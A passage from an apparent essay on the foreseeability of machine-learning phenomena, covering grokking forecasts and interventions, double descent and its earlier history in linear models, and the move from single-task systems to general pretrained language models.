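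The formula's average error was 17.7 per cent across 26 runs not used to set its constants, which had other learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The longest delay in these runs was 41 times the shortest. Runs with identical settings but different random seeds varied by about 20 per cent, so there was little room to do better. Adding a network without attention raised the average error only to 18.0 per cent, and adding problems with other moduli raised it to 23.3 per cent. On the smallest modulus, 53, the error was about 70 per cent.

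The formula can forecast the delay once a network has memorised its data, about a fifteenth of the way through the run in the worked example. But two of its inputs, V_star and κ, come from similar networks that have already grokked, so nobody could have known them before the first case of grokking. The formula also assumes that the network will eventually generalise, so it would presumably still predict a delay for x³ + xy² + y, the operation that Power's networks never learned. Nor did the tests vary the share of the table used for training, which was always 40 per cent in the modular problems, although Power and colleagues had found that small changes in that share can greatly lengthen the delay.

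### Does shrinking the parameters cause grokking?

V could predict grokking without causing it, so Truong and colleagues also intervened in training. Three networks trained normally, and all three grokked. In three others, the researchers held V fixed from the moment of memorisation, and in three more they switched off weight decay at that moment. None of these six grokked within 30,000 steps, roughly ten times as long as a normal run needed.

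Tests on another three networks complicate the explanation. The researchers multiplied all the parameters by 0.9 at the moment of memorisation, which cut V by 19 per cent. By the formula, this should have brought grokking forward by about 420 steps. The median change was a delay of 80 steps, though with only three networks the uncertainty runs from 353 steps earlier to 419 later. The group's explanation is that parameters have to change direction as well as shrink. If the full list of parameters is treated as an arrow, it had turned about 47 degrees since memorisation in networks that grokked, but only about 12 degrees in those that failed. Scaling every parameter by 0.9 shortens the arrow without turning it.

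The six failures also don't show that grokking was impossible under those conditions. Power's most famous network had no weight decay and took about a million steps, so a limit of 30,000 would have missed its success entirely. The same group's later work raises a similar doubt about the networks with a frozen V. In Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, they held the size of the parameters at different levels throughout training. Here they measured size by the norm, the square root of V. Networks grokked at whatever level the researchers held them, but the time they took rose steeply as the level went up:

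time to grok is proportional to e^(7.5 × r)

Here r is the held norm divided by the norm at which networks usually grok without intervention. Holding the norm 10 per cent above that usual level roughly doubles the time, and at 25 per cent above it, a 3,000-step run would take about 20,000 steps. The frozen networks in the earlier experiment had a norm more than twice the usual level. This is far outside the range in which the formula fits, so their delay could easily have exceeded 30,000 steps.

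The two papers are also in tension over layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network and so makes the overall size of the parameters matter less. In the later paper, the effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, and the group expects that fixing the total norm would do little in them. But the earlier paper's one-layer transformer had layer normalisation, and fixing its norm did stop it from grokking within the limit. The group may still be missing part of the cause.

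### Three formulas from one group

The same group had published an earlier version in March 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. In it they compare V at memorisation with V after grokking, V_post, instead of with a threshold, and prove upper and lower limits on the delay under simplifying assumptions. This table sets the three side by side:

| Paper | Situation | Formula | Evidence |
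|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, March 2026 | Parameters shrink freely | Delay grows with ln(V_mem / V_post) and shrinks with η and λ | 293 runs; 34.6% average error for forecasts made at memorisation |
| Truong and colleagues, May 2026 | Parameters shrink freely under AdamW | Delay = ln(V_mem / V_star) / (2κηλ) | 17.7% average error on 26 new runs |
| Truong and colleagues, June 2026 | Researchers hold the norm fixed | Time grows as e^(7.5 × r) | One exponent fits four different moduli closely |

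The logarithm in the first two formulas is compatible with the exponential in the third because they describe different situations. A network whose parameters shrink freely passes through high norms quickly, while a network held at a high norm has to learn there. The agreement between the three papers is weaker support than it seems, because all three are preprints that have not been peer reviewed, and largely the same small team in Hanoi wrote them. Nearly all the evidence comes from modular arithmetic and parity puzzles.

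The March and May papers also give different rates for how fast AdamW shrinks the parameters. The March rate was 1.41 times ηλ, while the May paper's κ of 0.24 implies about 0.48 times ηλ, a third as fast. Some of the difference may come from the curve fitting. The May paper explains that V eventually levels off above zero, so fitting a steady exponential decline to it gives too low a rate.

Other researchers doubt that parameter size is the cause. In their June paper, Truong and colleagues cite Golechha, who reports grokking on pictures of digits and on film reviews without weight decay and while the norm was growing. They also cite work by Notsawo and colleagues in which penalties that favour other properties, such as having few non-zero parameters, produced grokking. Manir and Rupa provide some independent support for the role of parameter size. They varied the network's design, depth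 and weight decay, and found that weight decay mattered most. Five of their networks had similar parameter sizes when they grokked, even though the delay varied several-fold between some of them. A forecaster could reasonably use the formula for small networks trained with AdamW and weight decay, but would need new evidence before relying on it elsewhere.

### Does anything like it happen in large language models?

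Grokking isn't confined to mathematical tables. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it with film reviews, data on small molecules and pictures of handwritten digits. But the effect was weaker than in the arithmetic tasks, and to get it they had to start training with larger parameters than normal.

Grokking should be rarer in large language models than in Power's experiment. Power's network saw the same few thousand entries over and over, whereas a large language model reads most of its training text once or a few times. Both Power and Nanda also found that the gap between success on training data and success on unseen data disappears when there is enough data. A developer would therefore expect performance on both to improve together across most of a large model's training.

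In 2025 Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies from different points in its training. The model had gone through its training text only once. They found groups of training examples on which the loss settled long before the model's scores on test questions stopped improving. Different groups settled at different times. They also looked at which of the model's specialised components, known as experts, handled each example. After the loss settled, different examples took more similar routes through the experts, as if the model were replacing separate answers with a shared method.

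The three call this grokking, though in a looser sense. Power's network received no new information during its long delay, so its late success must have come from reworking what it already had. OLMoE kept receiving new text, which could explain some of its later improvement. The evidence from inside the model makes the comparison more plausible but does not confirm it. Even if the three are right, different parts of the data went through the change at different times, so the model as a whole would improve gradually. A sudden jump like the one in Power's graph is more likely when developers train a model repeatedly on a small, specialised dataset.

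### Unpredicted in 2021, partly predictable now

Grokking was unpredicted. Neither physicists' earlier work on simple networks nor double descent led anyone to predict that a transformer would fail on unseen data for 100,000 steps and then master it. Few people had considered the possibility and dismissed it, since ordinary practice gave them reason to stop such runs long before the improvement appeared.

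With the tools of the time, researchers also could not have predicted the training step at which grokking would happen. The test loss was getting worse, so anyone who extended its trend would have forecast continued failure. Researchers in 2020 could easily have computed the sum of the squared parameters and watched it fall, but they would have had no threshold to compare it with. They could have discovered grokking by training a small network for longer, which would have taken very little compute, but they would have been observing it rather than forecasting it.

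Grokking in small networks is predictable in principle. Researchers can forecast it from Notsawo's oscillations or Truong's formula with much less computation than the full run takes, and Varma's theory predicted two effects that nobody had reported. But these methods all rely on someone having already seen grokking. Nanda's measures need the finished algorithm, Truong's formula needs a threshold from earlier networks of the same kind, and Notsawo had to know which runs grokked before finding the warning sign. Researchers can now forecast when the next small network will grok on a familiar kind of puzzle, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a network that is failing at an unfamiliar task is about to learn it or will go on failing.

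## Why did learning theory not anticipate double descent?

Besides the habit of stopping training early, which hid grokking, practitioners had a rule from statistics textbooks that a model with enough parameters to fit its training data exactly was too big and would do badly on new data. Yet they often got excellent results from such networks. In 2018 and 2019, researchers described a pattern, which they called double descent, that fits both the rule and these results. As a model grows, its error on unseen data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. Physicists had seen the peak in simpler models thirty years earlier, though people often cite double descent as a case where deep learning defied learning theory.

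### The textbook picture

Statisticians attribute a model's errors on new data partly to bias, which comes from the model being too simple to capture the real pattern, and partly to variance, which comes from it depending too much on the particular examples in its training data. Larger models have less bias and more variance, so the total error should fall and then rise as model size increases, forming a U-shaped curve.

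*Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 blog post by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, illustrates the bias-variance trade-off with points scattered around a cubic curve. A straight line misses most of the points, which is bias. A cubic comes close to the true curve. A polynomial with just enough terms to pass through every point also fits the random scatter, so its predictions between the points are terrible, which is variance. A standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, states more generally that a model with no training error will typically do badly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) described that view as still widely accepted.

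Learning theorists also prove generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on a model's error on new data. One of the simplest is:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, M is the number of different functions the model could represent, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, ln M is at most about 22 times the number of parameters. For a model with 1,000 parameters and a million examples, the error on new data is at most about 11 percentage points above the training error. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 examples, the bound is 1,900 points above the training error. No error rate can exceed 100 per cent, so the bound gives no information about such a network.

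Textbooks taught that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly, and large networks contradicted that forecast. Uninformative generalization bounds did not imply failure, because the true error can be anywhere below the bound.

### Networks that can memorise anything

One way to save the classical picture was to suppose that large networks are simpler than their parameter counts suggest, perhaps because their design or training restricts what they can learn. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. A frog might now count as a lorry, and there was nothing to learn except the list of labels. These are the percentages of correct answers for networks trained without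 the usual safeguards against overfitting:

| Network | Parameters | Real labels, training images | Real labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
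| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which gets 10 per cent right, so they had learned nothing general. But they memorised the random labels almost perfectly with the same training settings used for the real ones, and it took only a few times longer. When the researchers repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, the network fitted 95 per cent of the random labels.

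The experiment ruled out a class of explanations. Rademacher complexity, a standard tool in learning theory, measures how well a type of model can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum of 1, so bounds that use it give no useful guarantee. More generally, any bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples must give the same guarantee for the Inception network that classified 86 per cent of new images correctly as for the one that did no better than chance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that the networks generalise well without being limited to a simple class of functions.

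Safeguards against overfitting didn't explain the results either. Weight decay and random cropping raised the Inception network's accuracy on new images only from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent. The networks generally memorised random labels easily, but the small AlexNet failed to fit them with weight decay.

### The second descent

Zhang and colleagues had compared networks that were all big enough to memorise their data. Belkin and colleagues varied the size of a model from too small to fit its data to far larger than necessary. In their clearest experiment, they turned each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits into N random features and fitted a linear model to them. The error on new images followed the U shape until N approached 10,000, the number of images, where it peaked so high that the model was useless for classifying digits. With more features the error fell again, eventually below the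 bottom of the U.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained a small neural network on 4,000 images of digits. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9, so it had 40,000 numbers to fit. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units in this network. The researchers call the point where a model can just fit its data the interpolation threshold.

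Their explanation is that a larger model has more ways to fit the same data, and training tends to find a smooth one. When they fitted curves to ten points, a model with 40 random features needed coefficients with a norm of about 695. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother.

*Deep Double Descent* (2019), the paper behind the blog post of the same name, tested whether ordinary deep networks did the same. Nakkiran, Barak, Sutskever and their colleagues trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, with 15 per cent of the training labels deliberately wrong. As width increased, the error on new images fell, rose to a peak where the networks could just fit the training set, and fell again. A large network's error on new images also fell, rose and fell again during a single training run, with the peak where its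 training error got close to zero. A medium-sized network that only just reached that point by the end of training did better if stopped early.

The third version surprised the team most, because it involves the amount of data. They trained some transformers to translate from German to English on 4,000 examples and others on 18,000. At some model sizes, the models trained on more data translated worse. Fitting a larger training set takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moves towards larger models, and a model that was past the old peak may be at the new one.

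Nakkiran and colleagues unified the three versions with a quantity they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given network and training method can fit with almost no error. Widening the network or training it for longer raises this number. They hypothesise that odd behaviour occurs when it is close to the actual number of examples. When it is far above or below, they expect anything that raises it to lower the error on new data. They concede that they have no principled way to choose how much error counts as "almost none", and that they don't fully understand what determines how wide the range of odd behaviour is.

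The peak is also easy to miss. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, it flattened into a plateau, though it remained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. When the researchers stopped each run at its lowest test error, the effect mostly disappeared.

### The peak in a formula

A peak at the threshold appears even in linear regression, where researchers can calculate it exactly. Trevor Hastie, who had co-written the textbook with the warning about zero training error, also worked on the calculation. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) considers a model that predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an example by a parameter and adding the results. The true relationship has the same form, but the training data contain random noise.

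With fewer parameters than examples, one setting of the parameters fits the data best. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings fit the data perfectly, and researchers choose the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, also reaches this setting if all the parameters start at zero.

Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, s2 the variance of the noise, and r2 the sum of the squares of the true parameters, which measures the strength of the signal. When both numbers are very large and the features are independent of one another, the average squared error on new data is:

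- for g below 1: s2 × g / (1 − g)
- for g above 1: r2 × (1 − 1/g) + s2 / (g − 1)

Below the threshold, all the error is variance, and it grows without limit as g approaches 1. Above the threshold, the first term is bias and the second is variance. With s2 = 1, r2 = 5 and 200 training examples, the formula gives:

| Parameters | g | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
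| 180 | 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 220 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 400 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

At the threshold, only one setting of the parameters fits the data, including the noise, and its values are often huge. With extra parameters, the model can fit the same data using smaller values. Suppose one example requires the parameters to add up to 6. A single parameter must equal 6, and its square is 36. Three parameters can equal 2 each, and their squares add up to only 12. Smaller parameters change less with the noise, so the variance falls.

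The formula also reproduces the case where more data increases the error. A model with 200 parameters has an error of 3.5 with 100 examples and about 10.5 with 182, because the additional examples bring it close to the threshold. With 400 examples, the error falls to 1.

But the formula doesn't explain why enormous networks work so well. The smallest model in the table has the lowest error, and as g grows the total approaches 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero. This happens because 200 examples can't determine thousands of independent parameters, so the model misses more and more of the signal. Hastie and colleagues get a different result when the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. Each new feature then gives more information about those quantities, and the error keeps falling as the model grows and is lowest at infinite size. Pictures and text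 are probably closer to this case, since neighbouring pixels and words have a lot in common. But the correspondence with neural networks is exact only under special conditions in which training barely changes the parameters, and real networks learn their own features.

Hastie and colleagues show that a well-chosen penalty on large parameters lowers the error in their basic model at every size. Statisticians routinely use such penalties, which helps explain why few of them saw the peak.

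### Who had already seen the peak

Belkin and colleagues suggested that researchers had overlooked double descent for practical reasons. Classical statisticians worked with a small, fixed set of features. People who used more flexible models nearly always added penalties, and those who trained neural networks stopped early. The peak also covers a narrow range of model sizes, so a researcher who tried only a few could easily miss it.

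In a letter to the journal that had published Belkin's paper, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that researchers had not overlooked it. They list several earlier sightings:

- In 1989 Vallet and colleagues, writing in a physics journal, found the peak in experiments with artificial data. They used the same minimum-norm method as Hastie's formula, but varied the number of examples instead of the number of parameters.
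- In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings, this method improves as soon as one moves away from the point where the two numbers are equal.
- In 1998 Skurichina and Duin showed that a classifier stuck at the peak could improve if they simply added random features.
- In 2000 Duin published curves from real data that Loog and colleagues consider quite similar to Belkin's.

Specialists even had a name for it, the peaking phenomenon. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) also credits Krogh and Hertz (1992) with one of the first theoretical explanations for linear models. Nakkiran's team called it surprising "(at least to us!)" that more data can hurt, but this finding was partly a rediscovery. A reader of their blog post pointed out that more data can also hurt linear regression when the regularization penalty is too weak, and Vallet had already plotted error against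 the number of examples.

These dated, specific observations are strong evidence that the peak was knowable, but weaker evidence that anyone foresaw double descent in deep learning, because the early work concerned linear methods. Loog and colleagues acknowledge that Belkin's findings go significantly beyond that work, to neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees).

An early theoretical result also gave reason to doubt that the number of parameters was what mattered. In 1998 Peter Bartlett published a bound for neural networks that depends on the size of the weights, not their number, in a paper subtitled "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". According to Zhang and colleagues, this bound does not apply to the type of network they tested, and later versions for other measures of weight size did not seem to explain their results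 either. So Bartlett had the right idea about what to measure, but nobody could use his theorem to forecast how well a modern network would do.

### Did deep learning break the theory?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, rejects the idea that these results overturned learning theory. Contradicting the title of Zhang's paper, he writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He reproduces the supposedly strange behaviour with old methods. A 150th-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on higher powers fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predates modern deep learning, matches the networks' behaviour on CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels. A linear model with random features shows double descent.

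Wilson argues that a model can be flexible and still prefer simple solutions. If the data lie on a straight line, his polynomial fits the line, because the higher terms are penalized more and aren't needed. A similar preference was behind a result in Nakkiran's blog post, which showed that a polynomial of degree 1,000 could follow the true cubic closely. A reader noticed that the team's scaling of the terms favoured low powers, and when he removed that preference, the large polynomial overfitted badly. The team agreed, but added that it was still smoother overall than the polynomial at the peak of the test error.

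Wilson points to bounds that weight each function by how plausible it was before training, instead of counting them all equally. One version replaces ln M in the simple bound with the length of the shortest computer file that describes the trained network. If the 1.65-million-parameter network could be compressed to 10,000 bits, then with 50,000 examples and a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, its error on new images would be at most about 26 points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed nearly as far, because the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits of information. Its limit is more than 100 points, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing.

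This answers Zhang's challenge, since the bound distinguishes between two networks of identical design. Valiant published bounds of this kind in 1984, and McAllester extended them in 1999. But Wilson's examples for models with billions of parameters date from 2024, so the theory was consistent with large networks long before anyone could show with numbers that it covered them. The bound also can't be calculated until training ends, because the length of the file is unknown until then. Someone deciding in 2010 whether to build a much larger network could not have used it to forecast the result.

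Wilson's best historical evidence is that Christopher Bishop's standard textbook gave students an older lesson despite newer research. In 2000 Rasmussen and Ghahramani showed that a Bayesian score for comparing models can favour very large ones if the modeller assumes beforehand that the more complicated terms are small. Six years later, Bishop still used the same score in his textbook to argue for polynomials of intermediate size. Wilson attributes Bishop's result to a poor choice of prior assumptions.

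*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection. It argues that the second descent comes from using the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity, and that the curve returns to a familiar shape if researchers count the parameters a model effectively uses. In Belkin's random-forest experiment, for example, the team enlarged the individual trees until they fitted the data and then added more trees, so the horizontal axis measured tree size before the peak and the number of trees after it.

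Other researchers object in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) that the new measure defines complexity through the error on new data, so a second descent can't appear whatever the model does. With a measure of their own, they still found a second descent for random forests but not for Belkin's small neural network. Belkin's team had started networks below the threshold from already trained weights and those above it from random weights, which may have produced the second descent in this one case. However, when the team started every network from random weights, the curve was noisier but still had two descents.

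As the objection says, large networks often behave like simpler models. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 experiment in which, as networks grew past the threshold, the effective number of parameters they used fell on new images but kept rising on training images. Developers can still be surprised, because they choose the actual number of parameters and learn the effective number only after training.

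### Known in linear models, missed in deep networks

By 2000, physicists and statisticians had shown the basic pattern, in experiments and in proofs. They had published both the peak in test error and the improvement beyond it, but the field ignored their work. The interpolation threshold was also understood, since for linear models it is where the number of parameters equals the number of examples.

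Nobody seems to have forecast that deep networks would follow the same curve, but researchers could have found out in the late 1990s. Belkin's neural-network experiment needed only 4,000 handwritten digits and a network with about 50 hidden units, both of which were feasible then. Double descent over training time is the most likely to have been new, since Nakkiran and colleagues believe no one had proposed it before.

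Measurements from small models alone would have misled a forecaster. In the worked example, the error rises from 1 to 9 as the model grows from 100 to 180 parameters, and nothing in that trend suggests the drop in larger models. To predict the drop, a forecaster needed either the linear theory or the willingness to train a model that textbooks advised against.

The size of the second descent in a deep network is still hard to forecast. In *Deep double descent*, its short summary of the paper, OpenAI acknowledged that training steers large networks towards good solutions "for reasons we don't yet understand". Double descent is also weak evidence about the next language model. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because of how developers train them.

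## Was the move from single-task systems to general pretrained models foreseeable?

The move from single-task systems to general models took about thirty years, whereas GPT-3's few-shot skill, grokking and double descent each became known through a few papers. In 1990 a company that wanted software to translate letters, sort customer reviews and answer questions would have needed three separate systems. By 2020 it could try prompting one model to do all three. Researchers argued about the direction of their field throughout this period, which left many documents that show what they expected and when.

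### Cheap storage and statistical translation

The mathematician Warren Weaver made the 1949 proposal for statistical translation that Steinhardt cites for his storage shift. Researchers soon dropped the idea, giving theoretical reasons. When IBM's translation team revived it, they wrote that the true obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By then, they noted, computers were five orders of magnitude faster than in 1950 and could hold hundreds of millions of bytes.

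Given a French sentence f, the IBM team looked for the English sentence e that makes this product largest:

P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability of e as a piece of English, and P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. The team estimated P(f | e) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. P(e) is a language model, an ancestor of GPT-3 that predicted each word from only the one or two words before it.

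Steinhardt reports that storage prices fell from over $100,000 a gigabyte in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990, which works out at roughly 24 per cent a year. Steinhardt also notes that storing MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would have cost $4,000 in 1981 but only a few dollars when it came out in 1998. Extending the 1980s price trend to 1998 would have given a forecast of about $40, which is roughly ten times too high but good enough to show that researchers would soon be able to store such datasets for almost nothing. Weaver had already described what to do with the data. Both the cause of the storage shift and one of its main uses were therefore foreseeable.

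### Computation and neural translation

By the 2000s the leading translation systems were phrase-based. They cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up each one in a table built by counting translations in paired texts, and used separate components to reorder the phrases and check that the result read fluently. Engineers built and tuned every component. In 2014 Sutskever, Vinyals and Le at Google replaced all of these components with a neural sequence model, in which one network turned the sentence into a list of numbers and another produced the translation from that list. It scored 34.8 BLEU from English to French, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Google began moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016.

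AlexNet was a landmark in the shift that Steinhardt attributes to computation. This image network won a major competition in 2012 after about a week of training on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards. Steinhardt points out that researchers in 1990 could not have experimented with networks or datasets of that size.

Koehn and Knowles showed in 2017 why small experiments had been discouraging. They trained phrase-based and neural translation systems on growing amounts of English and Spanish text. With about 0.4 million words, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 BLEU and the neural one 1.6. With 24 million words, the neural system was slightly ahead, at 25.7 to 24.7, and with 386 million it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Anyone who saw only the smallest test would have had reason to abandon neural networks, but the gap narrowed as the data grew, so plotting both curves would have shown that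 they were going to cross. Banko and Brill's 2001 curves for a simpler language task also showed the ranking of methods changing with more data.

Few people acted on such curves before the 2010s. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Some said a funding culture that rewarded quick results on standard tests had contributed to the neglect of neural networks until 2011.

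### From word vectors to one general model

Neural translation still needed paired sentences, and most other tasks needed hand-labelled examples. Unlabelled text was far more plentiful. In pretraining, a network first learns from a task that needs no labels, such as predicting the next word, and developers then adapt it to a specific job.

| Step | What was new | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (word2vec, 2013) | A list of numbers for each word, learned from its neighbours in unlabelled text | Hand-written features, and words treated as arbitrary symbols |
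| ULMFiT (January 2018) | A network that learned to predict Wikipedia text, then to classify documents | Classifiers trained from random parameters |
| ELMo (February 2018) | Vectors that depend on the sentence, so "bank" by a river differs from "bank" with a loan | One fixed vector per word |
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | One pretrained transformer, fine-tuned as a whole for each task | A specially designed network for each task |
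| BERT (October 2018) | A transformer that learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides | ELMo's vectors and the task-specific networks built on top of them |
| Prompting GPT-2 and GPT-3 (2019–2020) | Instructions and examples in ordinary text | Fine-tuning for each task |

At each step, developers built less for the particular task. They still designed a network for every task with word vectors and ELMo, but added only an output layer with BERT and nothing with GPT-3. Pretraining also reduced the need for labelled data. On one task, Howard and Ruder found that ULMFiT, their pretrained model, was as accurate with 100 labelled examples as a model trained without pretraining on 100 times as many.

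The steps came quickly, but the method was already in use by 2015, when Dai and Le at Google pretrained a network to predict text and then fine-tuned it to classify documents. Training GPT-1 took only about a month on eight graphics cards, so many laboratories could have run the experiment.

Researchers disagree about how much of the advance came from size. Nostalgebraist, who also found GPT-3's scores unsurprising, argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that the smallest of the new models, such as BERT-Base and GPT-2-small, had already made most of the advance, and that scaling mostly made their existing abilities more reliable. This is a good reason not to overstate the role of parameter count. But BERT-Base learned from about 3.3 billion words, far more than any labelled dataset contained, so its success still depended on the scale of its training text.

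### Emergence and homogenization

In 2021 Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford, coined the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They described the field's history as two trends that advanced together.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* uses "emergence" for behaviour that a system learns in training without anyone building it in. In early machine learning, the way to do a task emerged from examples. With deep learning, the features a network uses to describe its input emerged too. With GPT-3, whole abilities such as in-context learning emerged. This definition is broader than Steinhardt's, which requires an increase in scale.

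"Homogenization" means that more and more applications rely on the same methods. Machine learning let researchers use one learning algorithm for many tasks, deep learning let them use one type of network, and foundation models let them use one trained model. Improvements to that model help every application built on it, and its flaws can affect them all.

Gururaja and colleagues counted citations in the field's main archive, and the results fit this account. In 2019, 21 per cent of papers cited GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. In 2021, 46.7 per cent cited BERT, although not every paper that cites BERT uses it. Their interviewees said that new students could start work within weeks instead of six months, but several worried about a "deep learning monoculture". Methods also became less tied to particular tasks. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces how researchers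 formulated each task between 2012 and 2021, for example as classification or as question answering, and finds that they switched formulations more often once pretrained models arrived.

### Who foresaw generality?

In 2009 Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They advised researchers to choose methods that could learn from unlabelled text because there was so much more of it. They also described a threshold, in which a program that filled gaps in photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly with thousands of pictures and well with millions. But they did not predict that a single model would perform many tasks.

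Collobert and colleagues came closer in 2011. They used one type of neural network for four language tasks, such as identifying names, and improved it with 852 million words of unlabelled text. They also asked whether a network could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" by closing the gap of 0.2 bits or so between simple statistical models and people in predicting text. The models needed 1.46 bits of information to identify the next character of English, and Claude Shannon had estimated that people need between 0.6 and 1.3. Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the passage.

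This was almost the idea behind GPT-3, but they had sensible doubts about it. They thought such learning might need prohibitively large training sets and that common phrases would dominate the measure, so they trained their network to tell real phrases from corrupted ones instead.

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, 2017) provided the missing evidence that more data would keep helping. More than two years before Kaplan's scaling laws, it showed that error fell along a power law as training data grew in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. The method could forecast how much a translation system would improve with ten times the data, but each curve covered one system doing one task, so it gave no indication that a model trained only to predict text would be able to translate.

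Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He drew on the history of chess, Go, speech and vision, and named search and learning as the two methods that scale best. The essay clearly predicted the direction of the field, but it appeared after BERT and GPT-2, when language processing was already moving to general pretrained models.

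### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern's essay contains the fullest early statement of the idea that scale alone could produce general ability. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they only need to train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He thinks this could happen because text contains traces of nearly everything people know. A model that has learned spelling and common phrases can reduce its loss further only by learning rarer things, such as grammar, facts and eventually reasoning.

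Like Ganguli and colleagues two years later, he notes that such gains barely change the average loss. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream because "she" likes it, always picking the right pronoun instead of guessing would lower a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

Gwern did not claim to have foreseen GPT-3. He had expected a smaller model, and thought the gains were tailing off in other large models. He had doubted the hypothesis since 2004 and now wrote, "I was wrong and they were right." He credits researchers at OpenAI, such as Ilya Sutskever, and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who decades earlier had estimated from computing trends that the first systems somewhat below human level would be feasible in the 2020s. He asks in the essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answers, "Not that I know of."

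He also argues that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money and hardware to build GPT-3 but did not believe in the hypothesis. In his account, DeepMind expected to have to invent the right algorithms for each part of the brain. His evidence is mostly public comment and the absence of rival models, so it is suggestive at best. But his argument fits how cheap BERT, ULMFiT and GPT-1 were compared with what large companies could spend.

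### What researchers believed

The documents above were selected with hindsight, so they are weak evidence of typical opinion. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 327 active researchers in language processing, conducted in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. Only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would practically solve any important problem in the field. Respondents had guessed that 47 per cent would agree, their largest misjudgement of colleagues' opinions in the survey. Half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and 51 per cent thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts.

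The statement about scaling was extreme, so the 83 per cent who did not agree with it did not necessarily fail to see general models coming. In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. The sample was also only about 5 per cent of eligible researchers, and it overrepresented Americans. Even so, it is hard to argue that the field considered general models inevitable in 2018 when, in 2022, half of the respondents still expected to need linguistic theory.

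Gururaja and colleagues interviewed researchers just as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and the researchers often described scaling as an obvious thing to do, with a high chance of success. A minority disagreed, saying that recent scaling had brought new behaviour where earlier efforts had brought diminishing returns. Hindsight may have made scaling look more obvious to the majority, although some of them meant that it was easy work, not that they had predicted its results.

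### Reasoning models as a new test

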